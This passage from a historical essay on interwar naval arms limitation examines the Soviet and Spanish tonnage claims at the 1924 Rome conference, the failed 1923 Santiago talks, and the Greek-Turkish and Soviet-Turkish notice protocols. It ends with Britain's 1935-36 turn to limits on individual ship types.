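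This was a considerable improvement on 1922. A government that thinks its quota unfair may tolerate it for a short time, particularly if it has no money to build ships, and in 1933 few governments had any. But the promise not to create a precedent was weaker than it looked. Delegates in 1935 would still have needed figures to start from, and the sizes of the frozen fleets would have been the obvious choice, so a country with no submarines in 1932 would have started the talks with none.

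Germany left the disarmament conference and the League in October 1933, after a dispute mainly about land armaments. The conference petered out the following year without adopting the British draft, so the non-signatories never had to decide whether its terms were good enough.

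## Quotas based on need and standing: the Soviet and Spanish demands

The League's officers in 1922 and the British draft of 1933 both started from existing fleets. At the Rome conference in 1924, the Soviet Union and Spain asked for more tonnage than their existing ships could justify. The Soviet Union claimed about seven times its usable battleship tonnage, and Spain claimed more than three times its own.

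A quota based on need is the tonnage a state requires for its defence, regardless of the size of its current fleet. A quota based on standing depends on rank, so a state asks for as much as its equals have and more than the countries it considers its inferiors. Delegates seldom keep the two apart, because a claim to rank sounds better when they present it as a need to defend the coast.

The League could not easily reject arguments based on need. Article 8 of its Covenant called for armaments at the lowest level consistent with national safety, and required the Council to consider each state's "geographical situation". In its 1923 report, the League's Temporary Mixed Commission repeated a principle adopted by the Assembly that the only possible basis for a country's military spending was what it required for its security, internal order and international obligations. A quota based on the size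 of a country's existing fleet did not obviously meet that test.

### The size of the Soviet claim

The best evidence for the Soviet figure is in *The Development of Strategic Concepts and Shipbuilding Programmes for the Soviet Navy*, by the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer (1997). Citing the League's Official Journal, Rohwer puts Yevgeny Berens's demand at "at least 491,000 tons" of battleships. This agrees with the Auckland Star's 490,000 and casts doubt on Reuter's 400,000. None of these accounts records a smaller figure that Berens would have accepted on conditions. Reuter's number could reflect such a figure, since the same telegram reported his demand to close the Baltic and the Dardanelles, but it described him as uncompromising on both points.

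A quota of 490,000 tons was 93 per cent of the British and American ceilings and 2.8 times the French one. It would have allowed fourteen battleships of the maximum size, compared with fifteen each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan.

The real Soviet fleet was far smaller than the 490,000-ton claim. The Times' *Soviet Ships at Brest* (1929) gives 23,000 tons for the *Paris Commune*, one of three similar dreadnoughts that survived in usable condition in the Baltic. The three together came to about 69,000 tons. Adding the burnt-out fourth ship and the one that France had interned at Bizerta brings the total to roughly 115,000 tons, less than a quarter of the claim. Even the Tsar's navy had never approached that figure. If Russia had finished all the capital ships under construction in 1917 and lost none, it would have had about 300,000 tons.

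Soviet yards were in no condition to build the extra tonnage. The cruiser *Profintern*, which accompanied the *Paris Commune* on its 1929 cruise, was only 6,800 tons, but according to The Times its builders had started it in 1913 and finished it in 1925. In August 1923, six months before the Rome conference, the Soviet government sold the hulls of three unfinished battlecruisers to a German scrap firm. Going from 69,000 tons to 490,000 would have taken twelve new battleships of the largest size, which would have cost about £84 million at the price per ton that Salmond gave for Britain's cancelled ships.

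### Four seas and four fleets

According to *Conference on Naval Strength*, Berens justified the tonnage by saying that Russia faced four seas and wished to keep a fleet in each. Only in this way, he argued, could it avoid being inferior to Sweden in the Baltic. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Russia has coasts on the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Arctic and the Pacific.
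2. In a war, a fleet in one of these seas cannot count on reaching another in time to help.
3. Russia therefore needs a separate fleet in each sea, strong enough for the enemies it might meet there.
4. The four fleets together require about 490,000 tons.

The coastlines were beyond dispute, and there was good evidence that the fleets could not help one another. In 1904 Russia had sent much of its Baltic fleet round the world to fight Japan. The voyage took seven months, and the Japanese destroyed the fleet at Tsushima when it arrived. A wartime survey of the Soviet navy, reproduced by All World Wars, gives the same account of the geography, although it counts five fleets by including the Caspian. By then a canal connected the Baltic with the Arctic, but it was too small for cruisers or battleships. In peacetime a battleship could move between seas, as the *Paris Commune* did when it left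 the Baltic in late 1929, put into Brest for repairs and went on to the Black Sea. In a war it would have needed permission to pass through the Dardanelles, or would have had to fight its way through.

The need for four fleets only weakly supports Berens's request for 490,000 tons. Sweden had 60,000 tons of coast-defence ships, the largest with 11-inch guns. The three Soviet dreadnoughts already in the Baltic exceeded that tonnage and carried 12-inch guns. Russia could be inferior to Sweden in the Baltic only if it sent some of them elsewhere or could not man them. A fleet equal to Sweden's in each of the four seas would have totalled only 240,000 tons, about half of what Berens asked for.

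The Soviet claim rested mostly on a possible war with Japan, although the reported argument mentioned Sweden. If Russia needed to equal the strongest navy based in each sea, it would require 60,000 tons in the Baltic to match Sweden, about 23,000 in the Black Sea to match Turkey's battlecruiser, 16,000 in the Arctic to match Norway and 315,000 in the Pacific to match Japan, or 414,000 in all. Without Japan, the total is 99,000, which is less than the Soviet government already owned on paper.

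But 490,000 tons would not have secured equality with Japan either if Russia had divided it among four fleets. Rohwer writes that in May 1936 Moscow decided to send 35 per cent of its new ships to the Pacific, 30 per cent to the Baltic, 23 per cent to the Black Sea and 12 per cent to the Arctic. Divided in those proportions, Berens's tonnage would have given the Pacific fleet about 172,000 tons, little more than half of Japan's ceiling, and the Baltic fleet about 147,000, an alarming total almost two and a half times Sweden's.

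Single national totals generally have this problem. If the fleets cannot move between seas, Sweden should care only about the Baltic part of the Soviet quota, and a separate ceiling for each sea would suit the argument better. A version of that idea returned in 1936, when, according to *Soviet Navy*, the Soviet publicist Karl Radek wanted any agreement with Britain to exclude the Far East fleet.

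### Closing the seas

The calculation above includes only the navies based in each sea, but the Soviet government also had reason to worry about navies based elsewhere. During the civil war, British warships operated against it in the Baltic, and in August 1919 British motor boats attacked its fleet in Kronstadt harbour. British and French ships also supported its enemies in the Black Sea. Compared with the Royal Navy, which could operate in any of the four seas, 490,000 tons was hardly excessive.

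Berens's demand to close the Baltic and the Dardanelles makes sense in this light, because a state needs only enough ships to deal with its neighbours if outside navies cannot enter its sea. Closure was therefore an alternative to tonnage, which raised the obvious question of how many tons Berens would give up for it.

The Washington treaty offered a precedent. Japan had asked for more than three-fifths of the American quota but accepted that share, and in the same treaty the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases across much of the western Pacific. Their fleets would have found it much harder to fight near Japan without those bases, so the promise reduced Japan's need for ships while leaving its quota unchanged.

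The officers at Rome could not offer anything similar, because Denmark and Sweden controlled the entrances to the Baltic and a convention signed at Lausanne in 1923 had just settled the rules for the Dardanelles. In peacetime, the convention let an outside power send a force into the Black Sea as large as the strongest fleet any Black Sea state kept there. A larger Soviet Black Sea fleet would therefore have raised the limit on the force Britain could lawfully send in, and so increased the Soviet need for ships.

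Closing the Baltic would also have alarmed Russia's smaller neighbours. At a disarmament conference in Moscow in December 1922, the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov had offered to cut the army to 200,000 men within two years if neighbouring states made similar cuts. According to *Soviet Russia*, a newspaper report on the conference, he proposed no cuts to the navy, saying it had already shrunk by 75 per cent since 1917. Finland and Estonia replied that the negotiations must include the navy. Since Germany was confined to old battleships, closure would have left the Soviet navy as the strongest of their neighbours' fleets and kept out the British ships that had helped Estonia in 1919.

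### What the Soviet government wanted

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet navy really wanted large ships. Berens had commanded it in 1919 and 1920, and Rohwer describes its leading thinkers in these years as an "old school" who believed in battleships. Some people proposed building eight. The Timaru Herald's *Soviet Naval Ambitions* (1924) reports that Leon Trotsky, the commissar for war, told the Naval Academy in June 1924 that Russia had negotiated to buy several modern warships from "an Asiatic Island State". According to earlier reports, Russia had asked Japan for the ships Japan had to scrap under the Washington treaty, as compensation for northern Sakhalin, which Japanese troops still occupied. Japan could not have agreed without breaking the treaty's ban on transfers.

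But a wish for some battleships does not show that the navy needed fourteen. Berens asked for nearly 120,000 tons more than the total for eight new 35,000-ton ships, the three usable dreadnoughts and the one at Bizerta, which together would have come to about 372,000 tons. The old school also had little political support. In 1928 the Soviet leadership gave priority to the army and chose coastal guns, mines, small submarines and torpedo boats for the navy, and Mikhail Petrov, who had argued for large ships, lost his post. The navy modernised its three battleships and started no new ones until the late 1930s. Rohwer calls the early plans "unrealistic dreams", which seems fair.

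The propaganda explanation is weaker, although Soviet diplomats did use disarmament for propaganda. In August 1924 Rakovsky told British negotiators that Soviet forces, including the navy, had fallen below 600,000 men and that his government would go further if others did (Rakovsky, *Déclarations à la séance de clôture de la Conférence anglo-soviétique*, 1924). A demand for fourteen battleships did not fit that message, and Berens made it at a private meeting. He may have wanted to embarrass the Washington powers by claiming what they had allowed themselves, but a proposal to abolish battleships would have embarrassed them more.

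A wish for recognition probably explains why Berens attended better than it explains the size of the quota he demanded. Britain and Italy had recognised the Soviet government in the two weeks before the conference opened, so he did not need a large quota to obtain their recognition. The United States still refused recognition, and the Auckland Star's *The Navy Ratio* (1924) reported that American officials preferred to stay away from the naval talks partly because Russia would be there.

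The League of Nations Union (1924), a London group that campaigned for the League, noted in its magazine that Russia had taken part at Rome "on equal terms". It thought the Soviet leaders would gladly accept a permanent seat on the League's Council as proof of their country's status. Rakovsky's August speech gives some reason to doubt this. He described the League as a means of enforcing unjust peace treaties and said his government could not join it. But a state may want equality with the great powers without wanting to join their organisation, and a quota between Britain's and Japan's would have expressed that equality well.

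The Soviet figure of 491,000 tons was most likely an opening bid, drawn up by officers who believed in battleships and approved by a government that had no money to build them. The security problem behind it was real, particularly the danger of outside fleets, but nothing the Soviet government did in the next ten years suggests that it thought it needed close to that tonnage.

### Spain's third battleship

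Spain asked for less, 105,000 tons. The *Hawera & Normanby Star*'s summary of the delegate's published statement gives no reason for the figure, but Spain may have based it on its own fleet or on the British quota. It equals the tonnage of three battleships of the maximum size, and Spain had owned three dreadnoughts until it lost the *España* in 1923. It is also one-fifth of the British quota, so it would have extended the Washington ratio to 5:5:3:1.67:1.67:1.

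The offer of 80,000 tons was enough for two 35,000-ton battleships, with 10,000 tons left over. A third ship would have mattered because battleships spend long periods in dock. A navy with three can usually have two ready for sea, but a navy with two may have only one. Spain could have fitted three ships into 80,000 tons by limiting each to about 26,600. This was still a usable size, and France chose almost exactly the same tonnage for the *Dunkerque* in 1932, but the Spanish ships might have had to face others of 35,000 tons.

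A case from need could start from Spain's coasts on the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, its two groups of islands and its protectorate in Morocco. Its strongest neighbours, France and Italy, were each allowed 175,000 tons. The argument would then be that Spain could not match either, but that with three modern battleships it could inflict serious losses on an attacker or make itself worth having as an ally. This is a reasonable argument for having a fleet, but it does not show why 105,000 tons would be enough and 80,000 would not. For the war it was fighting against the Rif in northern Morocco, Spain needed transports and ships to bombard the shore, and its old dreadnoughts could do the bombardment.

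Standing explains the quarrel better. The offer put Spain level with Argentina, Brazil and Chile, all former colonies of Spain or Portugal. *Conference on Naval Strength* notes this and adds "shades of Cortez!" The offer ranked Spain higher than its fleet warranted, since Argentina had nearly twice Spain's dreadnought tonnage. But by raising Brazil and Chile to Argentina's level, the conference had lowered Spain's relative position without reducing its fleet.

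Spain's behaviour at the League also suggests that it could well have left a naval conference in a dispute over 22,000 tons. In 1926 Germany obtained a permanent seat on the Council, and Spain, which had wanted one too, gave notice that it would leave the League. Brazil did the same. Spain later changed its mind.

Standing, unlike need, has a useful upper limit, because no state can rank above first. But a rank has value only if other states rank lower, so Brazil might have objected to Spain having its 105,000 tons even though that tonnage would not have made Brazil less secure.

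### The two claims under the same rules

The table below applies several rules to both states. The rows for need count only navies stationed in the same seas, which for Spain means France or Italy. Three-fifths is the share Japan accepted against the United States, so it serves here as a rough measure of what a defensive fleet requires.

| Rule | Soviet Union (tons) | Spain (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
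| Present strength: usable dreadnoughts, early 1924 | 69,000 | 31,000 |
| Present strength, counted generously | 115,000, with the burnt-out and interned ships | 46,000, with the *España* |
| Need: three-fifths of the strongest navy in each sea | 248,000 | 105,000 |
| Need: equality with the strongest navy in each sea | 414,000 | 175,000 |
| What the delegate asked for | 491,000 | 105,000 |
| What the conference reportedly offered | No figure | 80,000 or 83,000 |

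Spain's claim met the three-fifths test exactly, while the Soviet claim was about twice what the test allowed. This supports Spain's claim only weakly, because the Japanese precedent is the only reason to use three-fifths rather than a half or two-thirds.

The rows for present strength can also be disputed. The Soviet quota could change by two-thirds depending on whether a burnt-out hull counts as a battleship, or which country owns a ship interned in Tunisia. An inspector could examine the hull and a court could rule on the ownership, but the delegates could not have determined by inspection whether Russia had to be ready to fight Japan. The answer to that question could change the quota by up to 315,000 tons.

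### Why need has no natural ceiling

A navy's need depends on the fleets it might have to fight, and the governments that own those fleets calculate their needs the same way. If one state requires at least *p* times its rival's tonnage, and the rival requires at least *q* times the first state's, both can be satisfied only if *p* × *q* is no more than 1.

The dispute between Japan and the United States at Washington was of this kind. Japan wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage, and the Americans would accept no more than six-tenths. If the United States has 500,000 tons, Japan needs 350,000. To keep Japan at six-tenths, the United States then needs 583,000, which raises Japan's need to 408,000. Each round raises both figures by a sixth, without end. The conference stopped this escalation by refusing to calculate from need and by the promise about Pacific bases.

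The problem gets worse with more states. A Soviet fleet large enough to counter Japan would worry Sweden, whose larger fleet would in turn worry Denmark and Norway. Even if each government estimated its needs sincerely, the total size of their fleets would still rise. Every government is also the main judge of its own dangers and has an interest in exaggerating them before a quota is fixed.

Later Soviet plans called for far more tonnage with the same geography. In August 1939 the navy again planned for four fleets, with fifteen battleships of 59,150 tons and sixteen battlecruisers of 35,240, by Rohwer's figures. That comes to about 1.45 million tons, nearly three times Berens's demand. The Soviet Union still faced the same seas, but its possible enemies had rearmed, its treaty partners' ships had grown, and Stalin now wanted the biggest battleships in the world.

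In July 1924, within months of the conference, the League of Nations Union's magazine wrote that basing forces on a nation's needs, "or its conception of its needs", led to "interminable argument". It also reported that the League's Council had found the experts' differences too fundamental to provide a basis for a full conference. The British government was among those that opposed reconvening the experts, because it saw no prospect of a better result.

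### The reply: present strength rewards whoever armed first

The magazine also criticised the alternative, a freeze, which it said most states disliked. They had good reason, since a freeze favours whoever built first. Argentina, Brazil and Chile had ordered their dreadnoughts in a race against one another, and a freeze in 1924 would have preserved the results of that race for as long as the treaty lasted. The Temporary Mixed Commission had similarly warned in its report on military budgets that a limit based on a year of "uneasiness, foreshadowing war" would preserve armaments that the present situation no longer justified.

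A status quo quota also penalises restraint. Litvinov had boasted in 1922 that the Soviet navy was a quarter of its former size, although this was due more to collapse than to policy. The quota would have made that reduction permanent, while a government that had kept all its old ships in service would have kept their tonnage. Governments that expect a freeze also have reason to start building before it takes effect.

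These are serious objections to the fairness of the rule, but they don't provide an alternative figure. The practical compromise is to start from present strength and let a state argue, on grounds of need, for a limited, temporary increase. Russia could have had a ceiling of 175,000 tons, the same as France and Italy. That was two and a half times its usable fleet and more than it could have reached before the Washington treaty expired in 1936. The conference never made an offer that would have shown whether Moscow would accept joint fourth place, well behind Japan.

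Greece avoided the argument at Rome by asking only for equality with Turkey. This required Turkey's agreement, but no estimate of what Greece needed against the rest of the world.

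## Parity with a neighbour and notice of building: regional agreements

At Rome, Greece asked for equality with Turkey. Like Greece, most of the lesser navies had no plans to fight Britain or Japan and judged their strength against one or two neighbours. Argentina compared itself with Brazil and Chile, for example, and Sweden with the Soviet Union.

Parity has one advantage over quotas based on need. If two states each ask to match the other's tonnage, both can have what they want, and neither has a reason to raise its demand. But parity fixes only the ratio between the fleets. The governments still have to choose a level, since two navies can be equal at 20,000 tons each or at 80,000, and the one with the larger fleet will usually prefer its current tonnage.

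Parity also makes each quota depend on another. In a general scheme, a delegate cannot accept a figure until he knows his rival's, and the rival may be waiting for a third state's. If the rival is absent, as Turkey was at Rome, neither way of setting the quota works well. The conference could have given Greece a fixed number, perhaps 23,000 tons to match Turkey's damaged battlecruiser, but Turkey would have remained free to buy more. Or it could have set the Greek quota at whatever Turkey had, but then any Turkish order would have raised the Greek limit, and the treaty would have restrained neither country.

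Rivals could avoid this by bargaining directly with each other, and several did try.

### Argentina, Brazil and Chile at Santiago

The countries with the three largest South American navies had a chance to agree on naval limits at the Fifth Pan-American Conference, which met in Santiago from 25 March to 3 May 1923. *A diplomacia dos armamentos em Santiago* (Garcia, 2003) covers the conference mainly from the Brazilian side.

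Chile had put armaments on the agenda by proposing that all states cut military and naval spending in equal proportion. Brazil objected because it believed it was already behind. A naval officer told its Chamber of Deputies that the whole Brazilian fleet came to 59,000 tons, against 108,000 for Argentina and 80,000 for Chile. The Brazilian government wanted any ratio to reflect territory, population and length of coast. The Buenos Aires newspaper *La Razón* proposed using the value of foreign trade instead, which put Argentina first. At the preparatory talks in Washington, Hughes replaced Chile's formula with a reduction on a "just and practicable" basis, wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

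Brazil then invited Argentina and Chile to settle the matter among themselves at Valparaíso before the conference. The Argentine president, Marcelo de Alvear, feared that the smaller republics would see an alliance of the strong against the weak, and his government declined. That month, December 1922, Argentina learned that an American naval mission was coming to reorganise the Brazilian fleet. Argentine newspapers accused Brazil of imperialism for months afterwards.

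At Santiago the three governments quarrelled over how high to set the ceiling on capital ships, not over the ratio, since every proposal gave them the same ceiling. The table below shows how much each navy could have added under the proposals. It uses Garcia's tonnages for the existing dreadnoughts of Argentina (54,000) and Brazil (42,000), and about 29,000 for Chile's one ship.

| Proposal, April 1923 | Ceiling for each navy (tons) | Room for Argentina | Room for Brazil | Room for Chile |
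| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | 55,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| Chilean compromise, to 1928 | 66,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 37,000 |
| Brazil, for five years | 80,000 | 26,000 | 38,000 | 51,000 |
| Chilean compromise, 1928–1933 | 90,000 | 36,000 | 48,000 | 61,000 |

Equal tonnage ceilings would have affected Argentina and Brazil very differently, because a navy cannot buy part of a battleship. Argentina's proposal would have left Brazil with 13,000 spare tons, too few for a modern battleship, so Brazil would have been left with two ships that were older and smaller than Argentina's two. Under the Brazilian proposal, Brazil could have added a 35,000-ton battleship, while Argentina would have had to scrap a dreadnought to do the same.

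A Chilean delegate first suggested the figure of 80,000 in private. The head of the Brazilian delegation, Afrânio de Melo Franco, replied that he would rather see the conference fail, but on 21 April he offered to accept the figure. A year later, the experts at Rome reportedly chose the same quota for all three countries, although Argentina had already refused it.

The Chilean president, Arturo Alessandri, proposed the two-stage compromise on 24 April. It would have allowed each country one more battleship of the largest size by 1933, but until 1928 only Chile could have added one. Melo Franco advised his government against it, and Argentina rejected it before Brazil had to. On 30 April the Argentine delegate announced his country wanted no agreement that would increase its naval spending. The Brazilian ambassador then mentioned a confidential letter, sent to Chile in December, that had made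 any debate on armaments conditional on the Valparaíso meeting. The Argentines took this for a secret pact, and the talks ended. A cable in the Waikato Times' *Limiting Armaments* (1923) called the result a "complete failure".

Alessandri told Melo Franco in mid-April that Argentina was less afraid of Brazil's growth than of not knowing where it would stop. He thought the alarm would cease if Brazil named its limit. Brazil named a limit within two weeks, but the alarm continued, presumably because the limit left room for a new battleship.

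### What the three navies built afterwards

In June 1923 Alvear asked the Argentine Congress for 9.5 million gold pesos to pay for repairs, equipment and new ships. Over the next several years Argentina bought two cruisers and three submarines from Italy and destroyers from Britain and Spain. Chile bought six destroyers and three submarines from Britain, and Brazil bought one submarine from Italy.

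TIME connected the South American orders with the failure at Santiago, but added that Chile had built the continent's largest dry dock "in fear of Peru". Peru had broken off relations with Chile and stayed away from the conference, so even a complete agreement among the other three would have left out one of Chile's rivals.

None of the three ordered a battleship. Brazil came closest in May 1924, when Admiral Carl Vogelgesang, the head of the American naval mission, recommended a ten-year programme that included 70,000 tons of battleships and 60,000 tons of cruisers. Hughes was appalled and said he would sooner recall the mission than take responsibility for the plan. He wanted Brazil to build no class of ship beyond the largest tonnage that any of the three navies already had in that class. For capital ships that was Argentina's tonnage, which was almost exactly the limit Argentina had proposed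 at Santiago. The mission removed every figure from its advice. It is uncertain how much building this prevented because, as Garcia notes, Brazil carried out none of its large naval plans in the 1920s, for political and budgetary reasons.

### Limits that cost little

The delegates at Santiago did agree on one naval recommendation, that governments adhere to the Washington treaty's limits on the size and guns of individual ships. The League of Nations printed it in its 1923 report on armaments. The limits were the same for every country, so governments did not have to compare fleets. They also did not have to give anything up, since no South American navy owned or planned a ship that exceeded the limits.

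The same League report contains a much stricter agreement. On 7 February 1923 Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Costa Rica signed a convention in Washington that barred them from acquiring any "vessels of war". The convention, which was to last until at least 1929, also limited each country to ten military aircraft and set ceilings on their armies, from 2,000 men for Costa Rica to 5,200 for Guatemala. It based these ceilings on population, area and length of frontier, the kind of factors Brazil had wanted to apply to navies.

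The five governments could easily accept a naval quota of zero because they had no prospect of buying the warships it banned. None of them owned a warship larger than a gunboat, and the convention exempted armed coastguard vessels, which were the ships they could use. The ban also lapsed in a civil war or under threat of war from another state. The quota was nominally harsher than anything the League had proposed for Chile or Sweden. Argentina's proposed ceiling of 55,000 tons was far more generous, but it would have denied Brazil the one ship it wanted.

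### Greece, Turkey and the *Yavuz*

Greece and Turkey were at war until 1922, and the following year they agreed to a compulsory exchange of populations, which led to years of disputes over the property of the people who had moved. Their naval rivalry centred on the *Yavuz*, the damaged battlecruiser that Turkey had acquired from Germany in 1914. Once repaired, it would be faster and more powerful than any ship in the Greek fleet, whose main ships were two pre-dreadnoughts and the armoured cruiser *Averof*.

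Greece and Turkey each became interested in a naval agreement when they expected to be the weaker side. *Turkish-Greek Naval Power Rivalry in the Shadow of the Population Exchange* (Tağmat, 2024) cites a letter of June 1925 in which Fevzi Pasha, chief of the Turkish general staff, wrote that Turkey could not equal Greece even with the *Yavuz* repaired, and recommended a treaty to limit both navies. By 1929 the repair was well under way and Turkey had ordered destroyers and submarines from Italy. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, complained that he had asked Turkey several times to restrain its naval building and that it had responded by ordering more ships.

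Greek officers wanted to buy the *Salamis*, a battleship hull that had lain unfinished in Hamburg since 1914. Newspapers put the cost of completing it at between £1.3 million and £3 million. By the end of 1929 the government had dropped the idea and chosen light ships and aircraft instead, so Greece gave up matching Turkey's *Yavuz* nearly a year before it signed any naval agreement.

Greece and Turkey settled their property dispute in June 1930, and Greece agreed to pay £425,000, according to the Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Greek-Turkish friendship convention of 1930*. Venizelos then travelled to Ankara, where on 30 October he signed a treaty of friendship with a naval protocol attached.

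In the protocol, as Tağmat quotes it, the governments agreed to work towards a "parallel limitation" of their forces, taking each country's special circumstances into account. They also agreed that neither would order, acquire or build any warship or armament without giving the other government six months' notice. The protocol set no figures for the limitation, so the duty to give notice was the only definite obligation.

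Several accounts describe the protocol as stronger than it was. A newspaper editorial of November 1930, *Turkey and Greece*, reported an agreement on naval parity, and the encyclopedia entry *Ankara, Treaty of (1930)* repeats this, but the quoted text contains no parity rule. Kollaros, in *How Venizelos dealt with Kemal's "Blue Homeland"*, argues that the protocol froze a balance that favoured Turkey, and that Venizelos knowingly accepted what he considered a slight disadvantage. This describes the politics better, but the protocol did not actually freeze the balance, because either country could build whatever it liked after giving six months' notice. Veremis (2020) writes of a duty to consult, which fits the text's reference to an exchange of views as long as consulting does not mean obtaining consent. Kollaros also quotes the notice period as one month but then explains it as six. Tağmat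 and the 1930 editorial both give six, so one month is almost certainly an error.

The protocol may have taken some time to come into force. The Foreign Office minister Hugh Dalton told the Commons in May 1931 that, as far as the British government knew, the two countries had not yet exchanged ratifications (Hansard, 1931). Neither Tağmat nor Kollaros records either government giving notice.

Neither Greece nor Turkey bought another capital ship before the Second World War, though both went on ordering smaller vessels. The protocol only partly explains this, since Greece could not afford a battleship and Turkey already had the *Yavuz*. It may also have moved some of the competition elsewhere. Kollaros notes that the protocol did not cover aircraft, which Venizelos called a weapon of the weak, and suggests that Venizelos may have hoped to continue the rivalry in the air.

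### The Black Sea protocol of 1931

Turkey made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in March 1931, a little over four months after signing with Greece. According to a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Black Sea Navies* (1931), neither country would build warships to reinforce its squadrons in the Black Sea and adjoining waters without giving the other six months' notice. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Protocol* (1931) says the Turkish foreign minister, Tevfik Rüştü, and the Soviet ambassador, Surits, signed the agreement. It reports a ban on building "until it is intended to reinforce" the squadrons, which is plainly a garbling of the same sentence.

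The Soviet and Turkish navies had just become roughly equal in heavy ships, so neither had to build anything to catch up. The *Paris Commune* reached the Black Sea from the Baltic in early 1930, at about the time the *Yavuz* completed its engine trials, leaving each country with one capital ship of about 23,000 tons there.

Limiting the agreement to one sea avoided the difficulty that had made Berens's national total so alarming at Rome. The Soviet Union could build in the Pacific without telling Turkey, which had no reason to care. But the duties were less equal than they looked. Nearly any Turkish warship could serve in the Black Sea or adjoining waters, so the protocol probably covered Turkey's whole navy but not the Soviet Baltic fleet.

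The Soviet Union had gained its advantage in 1930 by moving a ship, but the cables mention only construction, so it is unclear whether the protocol also covered transfers. The protocol set no upper limit. When the Soviet Union laid down one of its enormous new battleships at Nikolaev, near the Black Sea, in 1938, the terms as reported required it only to notify Turkey in advance.

### Why governments accepted notice

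Notice was much easier to accept than a quota because the parties did not have to agree on a ratio or a level, and Greece did not have to declare in writing that it would remain weaker than Turkey. They also gave up little secrecy. The chief of the Greek naval staff already knew about Turkey's Italian orders in May 1929, and newspapers were reporting them. The protocol mainly gave governments more time, since each would learn of an order before the contract was signed, while it could still object or propose a bargain. The warning was only six months, but a modern battleship took about three years to deliver, so the other side would have had time to respond.

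The settlement of the property dispute explains better than the modest terms why Turkey ignored Greek approaches in 1929 but signed in 1930. Turkey had been on good terms with the Soviet Union for longer than with Greece. *Yardstick of Friendship* (Işçi 2020) traces the Turkish-Soviet relationship to a shared resentment of the postwar order from 1920 onwards, and the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and non-aggression in 1925. Argentina and Brazil had no such goodwill in 1923, so if Brazil had given Argentina six months' notice of a new battleship that year, Argentina would probably have ordered one too.

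Both causes mattered, but better relations probably mattered more. An earlier South American agreement supports this. In 1902 Argentina and Chile settled a dangerous border dispute, gave up the large warships they were building abroad, and promised each other eighteen months' notice of any naval increase during the next five years. With the border settled, they could accept cuts as well as notice. But Brazil was not a party, and its dreadnoughts soon set off a new naval race.

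## From tonnage quotas to limits on each ship, 1935–1936

While Greece, Turkey and the Soviet Union were promising each other notice of new warships, the great powers' tonnage quotas were coming to an end. In London in late 1934, Japan refused to sign another treaty that gave it a smaller navy than Britain's or America's, and on 29 December it gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The quotas of 1922 and 1930 would both expire on 31 December 1936. Britain looked for rules that other governments might still accept and settled on qualitative limits on each ship and advance notice of construction. Neither required a government to agree how large its navy should be.

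### What Japan's refusal left

Japan wanted a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for itself, Britain and the United States. As Hall explains in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), the Americans had little reason to give way, because they could keep their lead over Japan by outbuilding it. Britain needed a compromise more, because it could not count on outbuilding both Japan and a rearming Germany.

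Britain first tried to keep quantitative limits without calling them ratios. Lord Londonderry, a British minister, described the scheme to the House of Lords in July 1935 (Hansard, 1935). Each power would declare its own building programme for 1937 to 1942. The declarations would be voluntary, but the powers would agree the figures privately beforehand and give at least a year's notice of any change. The Washington ratio could then have survived in practice without appearing in a treaty. Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, said in a debate reported in Hansard's *Admiralty Office* that the method was indirect because some countries found it wounding to their national pride to accept permanent inferiority.

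Japan could see that the scheme was meant to keep its navy the smaller one, and it formally rejected the declarations in October 1935. France had already turned them down in favour of an annual exchange of information. The other parts of the British plan met less resistance. Japan had said in 1934 that advance notification was open to negotiation. Germany had indicated that it would accept the British limits on ship types, and *Naval Limitation*, an August 1935 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes guarded French approval of the principle. Britain had settled on advance notification and limits on ship types largely because other options had been ruled out.

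### The case for limits on type, and the objections

A limit of 35,000 tons for each battleship is the same for Britain as for Denmark, so a government can accept it without accepting a rank among navies, as the delegates at Santiago had done in 1923. The Irish Free State, which had no navy, saw the same advantage. In the *Memorandum by the Department of External Affairs on the London Naval Conference* (1935), published in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, Irish officials objected to quotas because quotas treated the British Commonwealth as one naval power. A treaty on ship types did not need to do so, although the Irish still preferred not to sign one.

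But the same ceiling does not affect every navy equally. A country with fewer ships may want each of them to be stronger than its rival's, and a limit on size rules that out. Japan refused to discuss ship types until it had parity in total tonnage, and it was already designing battleships of more than 60,000 tons. A ban on building a type also favours whoever has the most ships of that type, so it can preserve a ranking among navies without stating one. European delegates objected on these grounds in the winter of 1935–36 to an American proposal to stop building 10,000-ton cruisers, which they feared would put the United States beyond challenge.

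The British also expected such limits to keep existing ships useful for longer. The first dreadnought had made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. If nobody could build above a certain size, ships already at that size were less likely to be outclassed. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Atherton) to the Secretary of State* passed on to Washington a 1935 note in which Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's chief naval negotiator, said Britain wanted to prevent competition in new types and to reduce the size of ships and guns to save money. The potential savings were large. According to a Labour MP in the July debate, battleships had cost about £78 a ton in 1913 and the latest pair had cost £178 a ton, though part of that increase reflected the falling value of the pound.

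A limit on size and guns doesn't stop improvements in armour, engines or aircraft, so ships still become obsolete. It can also encourage navies to build bigger ships than they want. Vice-Admiral Taylor, a Conservative MP, complained in the same debate that Britain had built 10,000-ton cruisers, which were too big for its purposes, because 10,000 tons was the Washington limit and every other navy was building up to it.

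Notice of building plans was supposed to prevent surprise, giving governments less reason to build against rumours and more time to respond. This depended on the notices being true, and Germany had just given Britain a reason for doubt. In late April 1935 it told the British naval attaché in Berlin that it intended to build twelve submarines. It launched the first on 15 June, and all twelve were in service by the end of the summer. The Germans had evidently started well before they announced the plan, and the attaché wrote that it was humiliating to be expected to believe they could build a submarine in two months.

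The most serious objection to limits on each ship is that a rival can still build as many ships as it can afford, even if none of its battleships may exceed 35,000 tons. On 3 March 1936, for example, three weeks before signing the new treaty, Britain published a rearmament programme that included seven battleships, four aircraft carriers and twenty cruisers, all of which could comply with the treaty. By Hall's figures, annual spending on naval construction would rise from £11 million to £36.5 million by 1939.

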